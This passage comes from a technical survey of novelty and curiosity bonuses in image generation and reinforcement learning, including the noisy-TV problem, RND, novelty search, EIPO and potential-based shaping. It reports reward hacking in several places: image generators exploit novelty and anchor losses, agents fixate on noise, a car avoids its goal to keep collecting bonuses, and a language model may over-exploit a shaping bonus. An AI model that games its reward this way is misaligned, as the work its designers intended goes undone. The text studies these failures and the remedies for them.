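The other limit is a check by a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text. Every 25 steps, the decoder draws the current picture and the language model answers whether it still shows the subject. If the answer is no, the run ends. The answer isn't part of the loss, so the gradient can't push the picture towards one that the model wrongly accepts, though a run can still produce such a picture by chance.

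With both limits on, most raters in a survey found the results more creative than ConceptLab's for each of the eight subjects tested. The share was 70.8% for aliens and 75% for vehicles. The whole evaluation involved more than 600 people. Raters chose the more creative set of images, so their choices are little evidence of which system produced the more convincing vehicles.

### With the limits off

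To see what the bonus does on its own, Song and Elgammal turned off both limits and trained on "alien" with five random seeds. People rated the creativity of images from successive points in training on a scale from 0 to 5, where Kandinsky's default alien was set at 1 (boring) and 0 meant the image no longer showed an alien. Ratings rose to about 3 (interesting), then to about 4 (very interesting), and finally fell to 0. The toy example of a surprisal bonus showed the same rise and fall. One seed behaved differently, which Song and Elgammal attribute to the unpredictability of training.

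They read the result as confirming the Wundt curve, but the survey's scale makes that hard to judge. Berlyne's theory says that people dislike images that are too stimulating. A score of 0 in this survey meant that the image had left its category, so a dull blur would also score 0. The experiment is better evidence that an unlimited bonus eventually makes the subject unrecognizable than that viewers found the late images overwhelming. It also covers only aliens, which can vary more than a subject like chairs because nobody knows exactly what an alien looks like.

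### Cheap ways to be rare

Song and Elgammal also removed or changed parts of the method one at a time, and several of the resulting images show reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that image generators are prone to this because each reward captures only one aspect of a good picture, such as its beauty or its match to the prompt, and a model can exploit what the reward leaves out. Rewards for qualities other than novelty can cause the same problem; *GARDO* (2025) found that rewarding legible text in images could ruin the rest of the picture.

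When trained to produce an unusual handbag, the model first lowered the probability of the image by changing the background in unattractive ways. The loss applies to the embedding of the whole picture, so a strange setting can lower the loss while the bag stays ordinary. Song and Elgammal fitted another Gaussian to these images and penalised any resemblance to them. The model then switched to an unattractive visual style, which they also penalised. On the third attempt it produced bags with new shapes and colour patterns. The approach worked, but a person has to see and object to each shortcut before it can be blocked.

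In another test, training only the embedding of the adjective "creative" in a prompt for a creative handbag produced consistently unusual images. However, many runs converged on bright colours, which were an efficient way to leave the ordinary range. Training the added weights in the prior instead produced more varied changes, including structural ones.

Colour is a borderline case, because a brightly coloured handbag is less common and some people will find it creative. Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, asked ten volunteers what made altered artworks creative. The volunteers tended to mention a change in one property, such as a new palette or a different structure, and they described blurred or structureless images as uncreative. But shape probably matters more than colour. Han, Mahdavi-Amiri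 and colleagues (2025), in *CREward*, had five people with design training compare images of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. Their rankings for overall creativity correlated at 0.84 with their rankings for shape, 0.65 for material and 0.58 for texture, which included colour and pattern. A bonus for low probability doesn't distinguish between these properties, so the generator learns whichever change is easiest.

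When Song and Elgammal kept the anchor loss but removed the language model that checked the subject, the main subject in a run on "fruit" gradually turned into a human figure. The anchor measures whether the image as a whole resembles the word "fruit" in CLIP's embedding space, and a few small fruit motifs elsewhere in the picture were apparently enough to keep the loss low. The language model would have stopped this run. When they removed the anchor and kept the language model instead, the images slowly drifted out of the category.

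Richardson and colleagues had reported a similar problem in ConceptLab three years earlier. Without a cap on the reward for resembling the category, the generator began writing the category's name in the picture. An image containing the word "pet" scores as very similar to "pet" even if it shows no animal. Capping the similarity score removed the incentive to push it that high. In both systems, the novelty bonus drove the image away from its subject, and the generator learned a shortcut to satisfy the term meant to keep it there.

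### When the measure rewards failure

The same shortcuts can mislead researchers evaluating a finished system. The standard score for image generators, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of ordinary ones, and a lower score is normally better. Song and Elgammal object that this favours typical images. Some researchers on creative generation now count a higher FID as more creative, but broken images also raise the score.

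*Self-Creative Text-to-Object Generation using Semantic-Aware Spatial Weighting* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses FID this way, after filtering out low-quality images. By that measure, ConceptLab was by far the most creative system tested, with an FID of about 2,026 against 722 for one version of the paper's own method. But a vision-language model recognised the requested object in only 29% of ConceptLab's images, compared with 91% for the paper's method. The test is somewhat unfair to ConceptLab, which was built to invent members of broad categories, because the prompts used 950 specific object names. It still shows that a very high novelty score can come mostly from images of the wrong object.

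The method of Yu and colleagues includes a safeguard against this. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged and amplifies features near the centre of the image, searching for the settings that best combine matching the prompt with differing from the original image. Similarity to the original must stay at 0.7 or more, so that a badly distorted image can't score well just by being very different. This constraint also limits variety when the prompt names a particular species instead of just "animal". The outlines then converge on similar shapes, and most of the variation is in surface texture, the aspect of creativity that mattered least to the designers in the CREward study.

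A reward model trained to score creativity has the same weakness as FID. Han and colleagues trained one to predict which of two images people would find more creative, using labels from a vision-language model. They warn that it favours novelty over value and can give high scores to images that barely make sense, because its training pairs all met a minimum standard of quality. They recommend combining it with a separate check that the image shows what it should.

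### Steering without training

It is also possible to get unusual images without training on a novelty bonus at all. Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, intervene while a diffusion model is drawing. At each of 28 steps, a vision-language model looks at a preview of the unfinished picture and answers a question such as "What fruit do you identify in the photo?" If the answer is "apple", the word joins a list of things to avoid. The generator computes two directions for its next step, v₊ for the original prompt and v₋ for the list, and combines them as

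v = v₋ + s·(v₊ − v₋)

where s sets the strength. When s is 1, the list has no effect. Above 1, the picture moves past the prompt's direction and away from apples.

This resembles ConceptLab's growing list, but the generator's weights never change. Because no optimiser runs for hundreds of steps, the method has little opportunity to raise its score by writing "fruit" on the picture. The question also concerns only the subject, so a strange background doesn't count as progress. Each image takes 35 seconds instead of 22, while ConceptLab needs about eight minutes to train each new concept.

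Golan and colleagues collected 3,200 responses from 25 people on how novel each object was and whether it still belonged to its category. Only prompting a generator for something creative produced valid but ordinary objects. ConceptLab's objects were more novel but less valid, and the new method scored high on both. The automatic results point the same way but deserve more caution. GPT-4o could not assign about 87% of the pets generated by the new method to a known kind, but this measure is close to the method's own objective, which is to steer away from whatever a similar model can name.

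Golan and colleagues also argue that ConceptLab's training finds images that score well with CLIP but don't show usable objects, such as cups with no hollow and sofas with no seat. These examples fit the pattern of the fruit motifs, but the measured difference is small. A GPT model judged 86% of ConceptLab's images to be valid members of their category, compared with 92% for one version of the new method. Another version, which used a different vision-language model, also scored 86%.

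The timing of the feedback matters. When Golan and colleagues saved the finished list from one image and reused it from the start of a new run with the same random seed, the result was less creative. A fixed list of common kinds written in advance by GPT-4o also did worse, even with 28 entries. The words help most when they are added just as the familiar object begins to appear, so the method depends on a vision-language model that can recognise an object in a noisy, half-finished picture. It also depends on the wording of the question, which had to change from category to category.

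## Curious agents drawn to noise and irrelevant variety

A widely used novelty bonus rewards reinforcement learning agents for observations they failed to predict. With no other reward, agents have learned to get through several levels of Super Mario Bros. But the bonus also rewards an agent for watching static on a television, because static is unpredictable.

### Paying for prediction errors

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, set out the standard form of *prediction-error curiosity*, which works in four steps:

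1. A network φ condenses each observation x, usually a screen image, into *features*, a shorter list of numbers.
2. A *forward model* f takes the current observation xₜ and the chosen action aₜ and predicts the features of the next observation.
3. The agent acts, and the squared gap between prediction and outcome becomes its intrinsic reward: rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².
4. Training adjusts the forward model to make this error smaller and the policy to make it larger.

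The squared prediction error is a form of surprisal bonus. If we treat the prediction as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, the squared error equals the surprisal of the outcome, apart from constants. Unlike a frozen reference model, the forward model keeps learning, so a corridor that the agent has walked many times becomes predictable and stops producing a bonus. The agent then has to go somewhere else to get more reward.

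The features matter because a forward model that predicts raw pixels can be wrong about thousands of details that have nothing to do with the game. Burda and colleagues compared raw pixels with three kinds of features. *Random features* come from a network that keeps its random starting weights. *Inverse-dynamics features* come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. *Autoencoder features* come from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Raw pixels did badly in every environment. The autoencoder features worked but were somewhat unstable, so most of the experiments used random and inverse-dynamics features.

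### Playing without a score

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents saw neither the score nor when a game ended, because the end-of-game signal can reveal the task. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every moment alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, dying was just another event, and it usually earned little curiosity reward because it returned the agent to a starting position it could already predict.

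Curious agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent in a large training run discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

The researchers suggest that this worked because game designers lead players onwards with new things to see. In Breakout, each broken brick scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern. However, seeking novelty does not always raise the score. In ordinary Pong, the curious agent's games kept getting longer after its score had levelled off, because it was maximising bounces instead of points. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play.

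### Error that learning can't remove

Prediction error has two sources. Some of it comes from ignorance, which more experience can reduce, and researchers call this part *epistemic*. The rest is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the world and remains however much the agent learns. For a given situation and action, the expected squared error is the sum of the two:

E‖y − ŷ‖² = E‖y − ȳ‖² + ‖ȳ − ŷ‖²

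where y is the outcome, ȳ its true average and ŷ the model's prediction. The first term on the right is the randomness. The second is the model's own mistake, which training can bring to zero.

Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and a new corridor gives an error of 1 on the first visit and half the previous error on each later visit. The total reward from the corridor stays below 2 however often the agent returns. If the agent can also watch a fair coin being tossed, with heads scored as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is always 0.5, so every toss gives a reward of 0.25. After eight tosses, the total reward from the coin is 2, which is more than the corridor can ever give.

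Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment about an agent in front of a screen it can't predict. Burda and colleagues built the experiment, starting with a maze of nine rooms and a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel.

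In an early demonstration by Burda and colleagues in 2018, the television drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features. They reported the slowdown as learning curves, without a number for either type. In long runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers had not noticed the problem in their game experiments. They warned that it can occur without true randomness, because a weak forward model or information hidden from the agent can make a predictable event look random.

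*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports a trap of this kind in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes to rob banks. Leaving and re-entering a maze moves the banks to random places, and the player can drop dynamite that explodes at an unpredictable moment. A curious agent with inverse-dynamics features kept leaving and re-entering mazes and dropping dynamite. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it explored fell sharply. So a high game score, the measure behind the 75% figure, doesn't always show that an agent has explored.

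### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND) tries to avoid the problem by using a prediction task whose answer is never random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers from the same observation, and its error is the agent's bonus.

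The first network's outputs are arbitrary, but the second network reproduces them well only for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that the agent is seeing something new. The agent doesn't have to predict what happens next. As *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* explains, the output to be predicted is a deterministic function of the input, unlike a coin toss. If a television has 20 channels, the second network can learn the output for each one, and after that, switching channels earns almost no reward even though the next channel is still unpredictable.

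RND is best known for its success on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. It was the first method to beat average human performance on it without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Prediction-Based Rewards*, RND periodically found all 24 rooms of the first level.

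RND doesn't help when the television has a practically endless supply of pictures. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an action that replaced the next game frame with a photograph from a large collection. RND did well without this distraction but was vulnerable to it, apparently because the collection held so many different pictures. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, used white noise, so no picture ever repeated. Their agent carried the television through a maze and could watch it at any time while searching for a red box. RND gave its largest bonuses for the noise, and the RND agent did worse than one with no curiosity.

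Le and colleagues tried to fix this with a memory of past prediction errors. Their method rewards an error only to the extent that the memory can't reconstruct it, so familiar kinds of error bring little reward. Adding the memory to RND raised its average return in the maze by around 25%, to 0.9. The agent without a bonus averaged 0.85, and no other curiosity method in the test beat it. The memory reduced the distraction, but the static still produced a larger bonus than the red box.

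RND can also perform poorly without noise. In another test by Le and colleagues, agents with no task reward explored a single room containing three objects. RND agents reached the objects less often than agents that moved at random. Le and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited view, which kept its prediction errors high even for ordinary scenes. It is also unclear how much of RND's success comes from seeking novelty. In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal found that RND neither measures novelty accurately nor optimises it well.

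### Filtering out the noise

Inverse-dynamics features were an earlier attempt to filter out noise. They come from a network trained only to identify the agent's action. The network doesn't need to encode leaves blowing in the background, so the leaves can't cause prediction errors. The filter fails when the agent's own actions trigger the noise. To recognise the action "change the channel", the network has to use the picture on the screen, so the picture becomes part of the features. The features can also omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

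Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it. Their forward model predicts both the next observation and a variance σ², which represents how random that observation should be. The bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of σ². To learn the variance, the model minimises

error² / (2σ²) + (λ/2)·log σ²

The first term lets the model reduce the penalty for a wrong prediction by raising σ². The second term penalizes raising σ², and λ sets the strength of that penalty. In small grid worlds, a television that badly hampered ordinary curiosity had almost no effect on this method. The method also did better than RND and inverse-dynamics features in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when the distracting photographs were present, although both alternatives did better without them.

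The variance estimate doesn't separate randomness in the environment from error due to the agent's ignorance. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives σ² = error²/λ, where error² is the average squared error in similar situations. At λ = 1, the estimate therefore equals the whole average squared error, including any part that the agent could still learn to remove. The method relies on the error in new places being larger than the estimated variance when the agent arrives. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, which an exploring agent is meant to seek out.

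In Bank Heist, subtracting the noise got the agent out of its trap. It covered more of the maze and scored worse.

### Paying for learning progress

Another remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the amount by which predictions improve. In the toy example, the first return to the corridor cuts the error from 1 to 0.5, so the agent gets a reward. The coin's average error stays at 0.25, so tossing it brings no reward on average. The idea is old, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces how the noisy TV led researchers to it from rewarding errors. But improvement is hard to measure efficiently, which is one reason for the simpler approach of RND.

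Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a way to measure it called *learning progress monitoring*. A forward model predicts the next observation and learns from new experience at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns to predict how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

log(expected error before the update) − log(error after the update)

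Because of the logarithms, halving a small error pays as much as halving a large one.

Comparing the current forward model directly with a saved older one can make the bonus negative even when the new data were informative, because the older model may happen to predict an outcome well. Hou and colleagues prove that averaging over possible earlier models avoids this. The proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, which may not be true of real noise.

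One test used handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Learning progress monitoring reduced the bonuses for both to zero after about 150 steps. Subtracting estimated noise took about 400 steps to do the same, and until then the two bonuses differed, which would have drawn an agent towards the random digits.

Hou and colleagues also compared the methods in Mountain Car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and replaced its true position and speed with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each method explored. *Disagreement* rewards the agent when several forward models make different predictions. It resists noise in principle, because models trained on enough noise will all predict its average.

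| Bonus | Explored without noise | Explored with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress did best in the noisy version, but it led disagreement by only six points, and its results varied by about 15 points either way over five runs. Without noise, it explored less than disagreement or inverse-dynamics features. The method that subtracts estimated noise did poorly even without noise, possibly because its settings didn't suit the task.

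The results were similar in a three-room maze. Learning progress monitoring reached the most places when one wall showed random pixels and when standing still brought up a random photograph. In the plain maze, it came narrowly second to a method that rewards observations far from earlier ones in the same attempt. In Montezuma's Revenge, it achieved a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million.

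All of these distractions were random. A learning-progress bonus should still be vulnerable to a television that plays thousands of different films, each of which the agent could gradually learn to predict. The agent would keep receiving the bonus as its predictions improved, although nothing it learned would help it get out of the maze.

### Novelty search

Variety can be useless even when it isn't random, and *novelty search* is the clearest example. It is a method from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, picks some as parents and makes altered copies of them. The program normally picks the candidates closest to a goal, but in novelty search it picks those whose behaviour differs most from behaviour already seen.

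Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, give the score. The designer first chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot stops. The novelty of a behaviour x is then its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k)·Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. The archive keeps the search from returning to old behaviours and counting them as new. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours scores 2, and one that stops 10, 11 and 12 metres away scores 11.

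Novelty search did well in *deceptive* mazes, where dead ends lie close to the goal and the real route first leads away from it. In the original experiments, each candidate was a small neural network steering a simulated robot. On the harder of two mazes, a search that rewarded robots for finishing near the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, and novelty search succeeded in 39.

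The reward for finishing near the goal favoured robots that got stuck in the dead ends and eliminated those on the right route. Novelty search rewards robots for stopping where few others have, so once several have stopped in a dead end, another earns little there and can earn more by going further along other paths. Woolley and Stanley describe a similar result from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Users arrived at a picture of a skull in 74 generations without setting out to make one. When the researchers made that skull the goal of an automated search, 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

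### Where novelty search gets lost

The maze's outer walls helped novelty search by limiting where robots could go. When the experimenters removed two of them, robots could drive off into empty space, and each new stopping place there counted as novel. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2.

The size of the behaviour space alone doesn't explain this problem. In the walled maze, describing each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one gave 400 numbers and a vastly larger space of possible behaviours, yet novelty search did about as well as before. The walls still limited what a robot could do, and the algorithm started with simple networks and added connections gradually, so it tended to try simple behaviours before chaotic ones. Success fell to 11 of 40 runs when the description was reduced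 to a single number, the robot's distance from the goal, because a robot in a dead end could then look identical to one on the right path.

So the result depends on whether the differences that earn novelty matter for the task. Curiosity has the same weakness. Suppose an agent is described by two coordinates for its position and 100 pixels from a television, all scaled from 0 to 1. Crossing the maze from corner to corner changes the squared distance by 2. The squared distance between two frames of static averages about 16.7, because the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6. Even with 10,000 old frames in the archive, a new one would almost certainly be further from all of them than the maze's opposite corners are from each other. Watching the television would therefore earn more novelty than exploring the maze.

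Prediction error gives the same ranking. Even the best guess for each random pixel has an average squared error of 1/12, which adds up to about 8.3 for the whole screen and never falls. A reward for learning progress excludes the static but not the films. The image generator that put an ordinary handbag against a strange background exploited the same flaw.

### Restricting which novelty counts

In *minimal criteria* novelty search, only candidates that pass a basic test can reproduce. In the maze with missing walls, the test could be that the robot finishes inside the original boundary. A robot that ended up in the empty space outside would then not reproduce, but one inside the maze could still explore away from the goal. In two maze experiments, minimal criteria novelty search found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a search for the goal.

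It works like a quality gate and depends just as much on the choice of threshold. A strict test can eliminate the odd intermediate behaviours that make novelty search useful. If no candidate passes at the start, the test doesn't distinguish between them, and the search has nothing to guide it.

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) extended the idea by evolving mazes and robots together. To reproduce, a robot has to solve at least one maze, and a maze has to be solvable by at least one robot. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes. The criterion excludes impossible mazes and robots that can't solve any maze, but it provides no way to tell which of the solvable mazes are worth having.

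A person can see which robots are making progress without having to write down a rule for it. Woolley and Stanley let a user pick promising robots from a display and then request a short burst of novelty search starting from them. This method solved the deceptive mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone, and eight to ten times faster in clock time, including the time the person took to choose.

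*Quality-diversity* algorithms measure performance but use it only to compare candidates that behave similarly. The best-known, MAP-Elites, divides the space of behaviours into a grid and stores the best candidate found for each cell. For walking robots, one axis might be body height and the other how often the feet touch the ground. A new robot enters the grid if its cell is empty or if it walks faster than the robot already there. A short robot that hops therefore competes only with other short hoppers, and a faster tall robot can't replace it.

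When an algorithm keeps only the best robot in each cell of a grid, a very strange robot can't make up for walking badly once its cell has a better occupant, as it could under a weighted sum of quality and novelty. The grid also limits the reward for useless variety, since each empty cell can be filled only once. But it still keeps the best robot of a useless kind, and somebody has to choose the axes. With ten divisions per axis, two axes give 100 cells and ten axes give ten billion. If one axis recorded the picture on a television, the algorithm would store a separate robot for each range of pictures, even if all of them walked the same way.

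## Exploration bonuses that cost task performance or break safety limits

A novelty bonus can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose an agent has ten moves per episode. A goal four moves to its right gives a task reward of 1 for each remaining move spent there. A noisy television one move to its left gives a curiosity bonus of 0.8 for each remaining move spent there. Because the television is closer, going to it scores 7.2, while going to the goal scores 6. The policy that maximises task reward plus bonus therefore never does the task.

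A bonus below 0.67 per move or episodes of more than 16 moves would fix this example. But the designer often doesn't know how far away the goal is, and too small a bonus may not lead the agent to it.

Whether a bonus helps also depends on the task reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path on a grid. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, so the agent had to remember where it had failed. The bonus, called E3B, rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. It resets every episode, so it never fades permanently. The table shows success rates without and with the bonus for five kinds of network memory and one network without memory.

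| Network | Reward only for finishing | Reward for each step of progress | Small penalty for leaving the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 31% → 18% | 0% → 17% |
| LSTM | 14% → 17% | 26% → 18% | 0% → 17% |
| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 75% → 61% | 0% → 55% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 67% → 65% | 0% → 58% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 44% → 31% | 0% → 31% |
| No memory | 6% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 0% → 0% |

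When the task reward already guided the agent along the path, the bonus clearly lowered success in four of the five networks with memory. With the small penalty, every agent without a bonus stopped attempting the path, although following it to the end was still the best policy. The bonus got the agents with memory moving again.

### Requiring full task performance

One remedy is to let the agent collect the bonus only if this doesn't reduce its task reward. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, while requiring the policy to earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy. In the example, this rules out the television, which earns no task reward out of a possible 6.

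The standard way to handle such a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight α ≥ 0 that makes violations costly:

min over α of max over π of [J_mixed(π) + α·(J_task(π) − J*_task)]

where J_mixed is the expected total of task reward and bonus, J_task is the expected task reward alone, and J*_task is the highest task reward that any policy can achieve. Collecting terms shows that the mixed policy now receives 1 + α times the task reward, plus the bonus. In the example, the goal is worth 6(1 + α) and the television 7.2, so the goal wins once α exceeds 0.2.

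Because J*_task is not known in advance, Chen and colleagues' algorithm, EIPO, trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses that policy's task reward as a stand-in. Training alternates between two stages. In one, the mixed policy acts and the task-only policy learns from the resulting data; in the other, they swap roles. The algorithm switches stages when its objective stops improving, because switching at every update hurt performance. After each stage in which the mixed policy learns, EIPO raises α if that policy gets less task reward than the task-only policy and lowers α if it gets more.

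If neither policy has found any task reward, the condition holds trivially, so the agent is free to explore. Once the mixed policy finds some reward, the task-only policy can learn from the discovery and raise the standard that the mixed policy must meet. Each policy learns from the other's actions, so the method assumes that the two stay similar.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with RND as the bonus. They estimated that an agent with RND had a 0.49 probability of outscoring an agent trained on task reward alone on a game, so the bonus gave no overall advantage. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring the task-only agent. A variant that kept the two policies similar but dropped the condition on task reward did no better against the task-only agent than RND with rescaled rewards.

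On games where RND already helped, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than RND's, but the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a different curiosity bonus. Its condition comes from an exact optimisation problem that the algorithm only approximates, so a trained agent may still lose task reward.

A bonus that disappears by itself would also stop distorting the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that bonuses for gaining information about the environment fall to zero as the agent becomes certain how the environment works. Reducing the bonus on a fixed schedule is simpler, and it beat a constant bonus in the Atari tests. EIPO still had a 0.59 probability of outscoring the scheduled bonus, perhaps because some games, such as Carnival, needed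 more exploration late in training.

### Bonuses that cancel out

*Potential-based shaping* pays an agent for entering a promising situation and takes the payment back when it leaves. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γ·φ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. Over N moves, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted total is γᴺ·φ(s_N) − φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, only −φ(s₀) remains, which no policy can change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in any environment.

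If the television room has a potential of 0.8 and every other place has zero, then with γ = 1 the agent gains 0.8 when it enters, gets nothing while it watches, and loses 0.8 when it leaves or the episode ends. With γ = 0.95, it also loses 0.04 for each move it spends watching.

The usual novelty bonuses are not potential-based. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that bonuses based on visit counts, prediction error and random network distillation (RND) can all change the optimal policy. These bonuses depend on what the agent has seen before, not only on its current state as the potential φ(s) does.

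Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, meaning everything it has observed, done and received during training. (A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, treats what the agent knows as part of its situation.) They prove two results:

- When training searches for a good *learning algorithm*, a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best algorithm unchanged if and only if it has the potential-based form.
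- When an agent learns an ordinary policy, the potential must also never fall and must have an upper limit. Eventually, any policy that maximises task reward plus bonus comes within any chosen margin of the best task reward.

The second result holds because the potential only rises and has a ceiling, so after some point no episode can raise it by more than a tiny amount, and the bonus can no longer compensate for lost task reward. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length; if one ends early, the agent must receive the rest of its bonus at the last step. Neither result requires a model of the environment. But the second gives no limit on how long it takes to reach that point, and neither ensures that training finds the best policy.

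In one test, an agent could pull any of 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When its bonus came from a potential equal to the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it would have without a bonus, then settled on the one that gave the reward. When the bonus was instead for the entropy of its last ten pulls, the agent kept leaving that lever to pull others.

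*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that if episodes can end early, a bonus given at every step can favour longer ones. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Lidayan and colleagues found that the car learned to avoid the goal when it was given a bonus for its current distance from the bottom, since reaching the goal would stop the bonuses. Using that distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but didn't speed up learning. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

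### Curiosity without the television

Lidayan and colleagues convert curiosity by splitting it into two potentials. The first measures how unfamiliar the current state is to a fixed prediction model, so an agent that goes to the television can't accumulate reward by staying there. The second is the best accuracy the agent's forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of test transitions, smoothed over time. The agent can't keep raising that accuracy by watching random pictures.

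A test of the converted bonus used a row of eight states with a reward at the far end and a "television" near the start that moved the agent randomly between two states. When an ordinary curiosity bonus had a large enough weight, the agent reliably watched the television and earned almost no task reward. With the converted bonus, the agent found the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus and kept collecting it.

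The demonstration is tiny and uses a fixed, hand-written prediction model. In a larger environment, both the model and the test transitions would need refreshing as the agent learned. But the model must stay fixed within each episode, and the test set must stay fixed long enough for the accuracy to level off. Refreshing the test set too often would let the agent get bonuses again for things that don't matter.

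A shaping reward that preserves the best policy can still cause problems during training. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which uses such a reward in a language model, warns that the model may over-exploit the bonus while it is being trained. For a robot, problems during training can include broken parts.

### A robot hand that avoided contact

*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation and then in hardware. It measured impact as the increase in force from one time step to the next, so pushing hard was acceptable if the force built up gradually.

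When the simulated hand was rewarded only for curiosity about its surroundings, its hardest impact in each run was between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding a penalty for hard impacts reduced this to between 0 and 5 newtons. But when the task was to press a block with more than 5 newtons, a hand trained with only the task reward and the penalty learned to avoid touching anything, because it was penalized before it ever received the task reward. The agents on the invisible path gave up in much the same way when they were penalized slightly for leaving the path.

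With an ordinary curiosity bonus, the hand explored unusual finger positions and seldom touched the block. The researchers instead rewarded it for failing to predict the impact penalty. Very hard blows are also difficult to predict, so this bonus could easily have encouraged them, and the researchers reduced it as the penalty grew. The hand then learned to press the block gently, and it learned as quickly as a hand trained without a penalty.

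A second block "broke" if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. Agents trained on task reward alone broke the block a few times and then avoided it. When training added a penalty for hard impacts and a bonus for mispredicting that penalty, the simulated hand learned the task, and the real hand learned it more consistently than with any other combination tested. The penalty discourages hard impacts but does not prevent them, because a large enough task reward or bonus can outweigh it.

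### Correcting unsafe actions

A *safety layer* changes an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. In Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, a small network learns from earlier data how each action changes a measured quantity c, such as temperature or position. The model is linear in the action a, so the predicted next value is c + g·a, where g depends on the current state. If the agent proposes an action a₀ that would take this above a limit C, the layer makes the smallest correction that keeps it within the limit:

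a = a₀ − λg, with λ = max(0, (c + g·a₀ − C) / (g·g))

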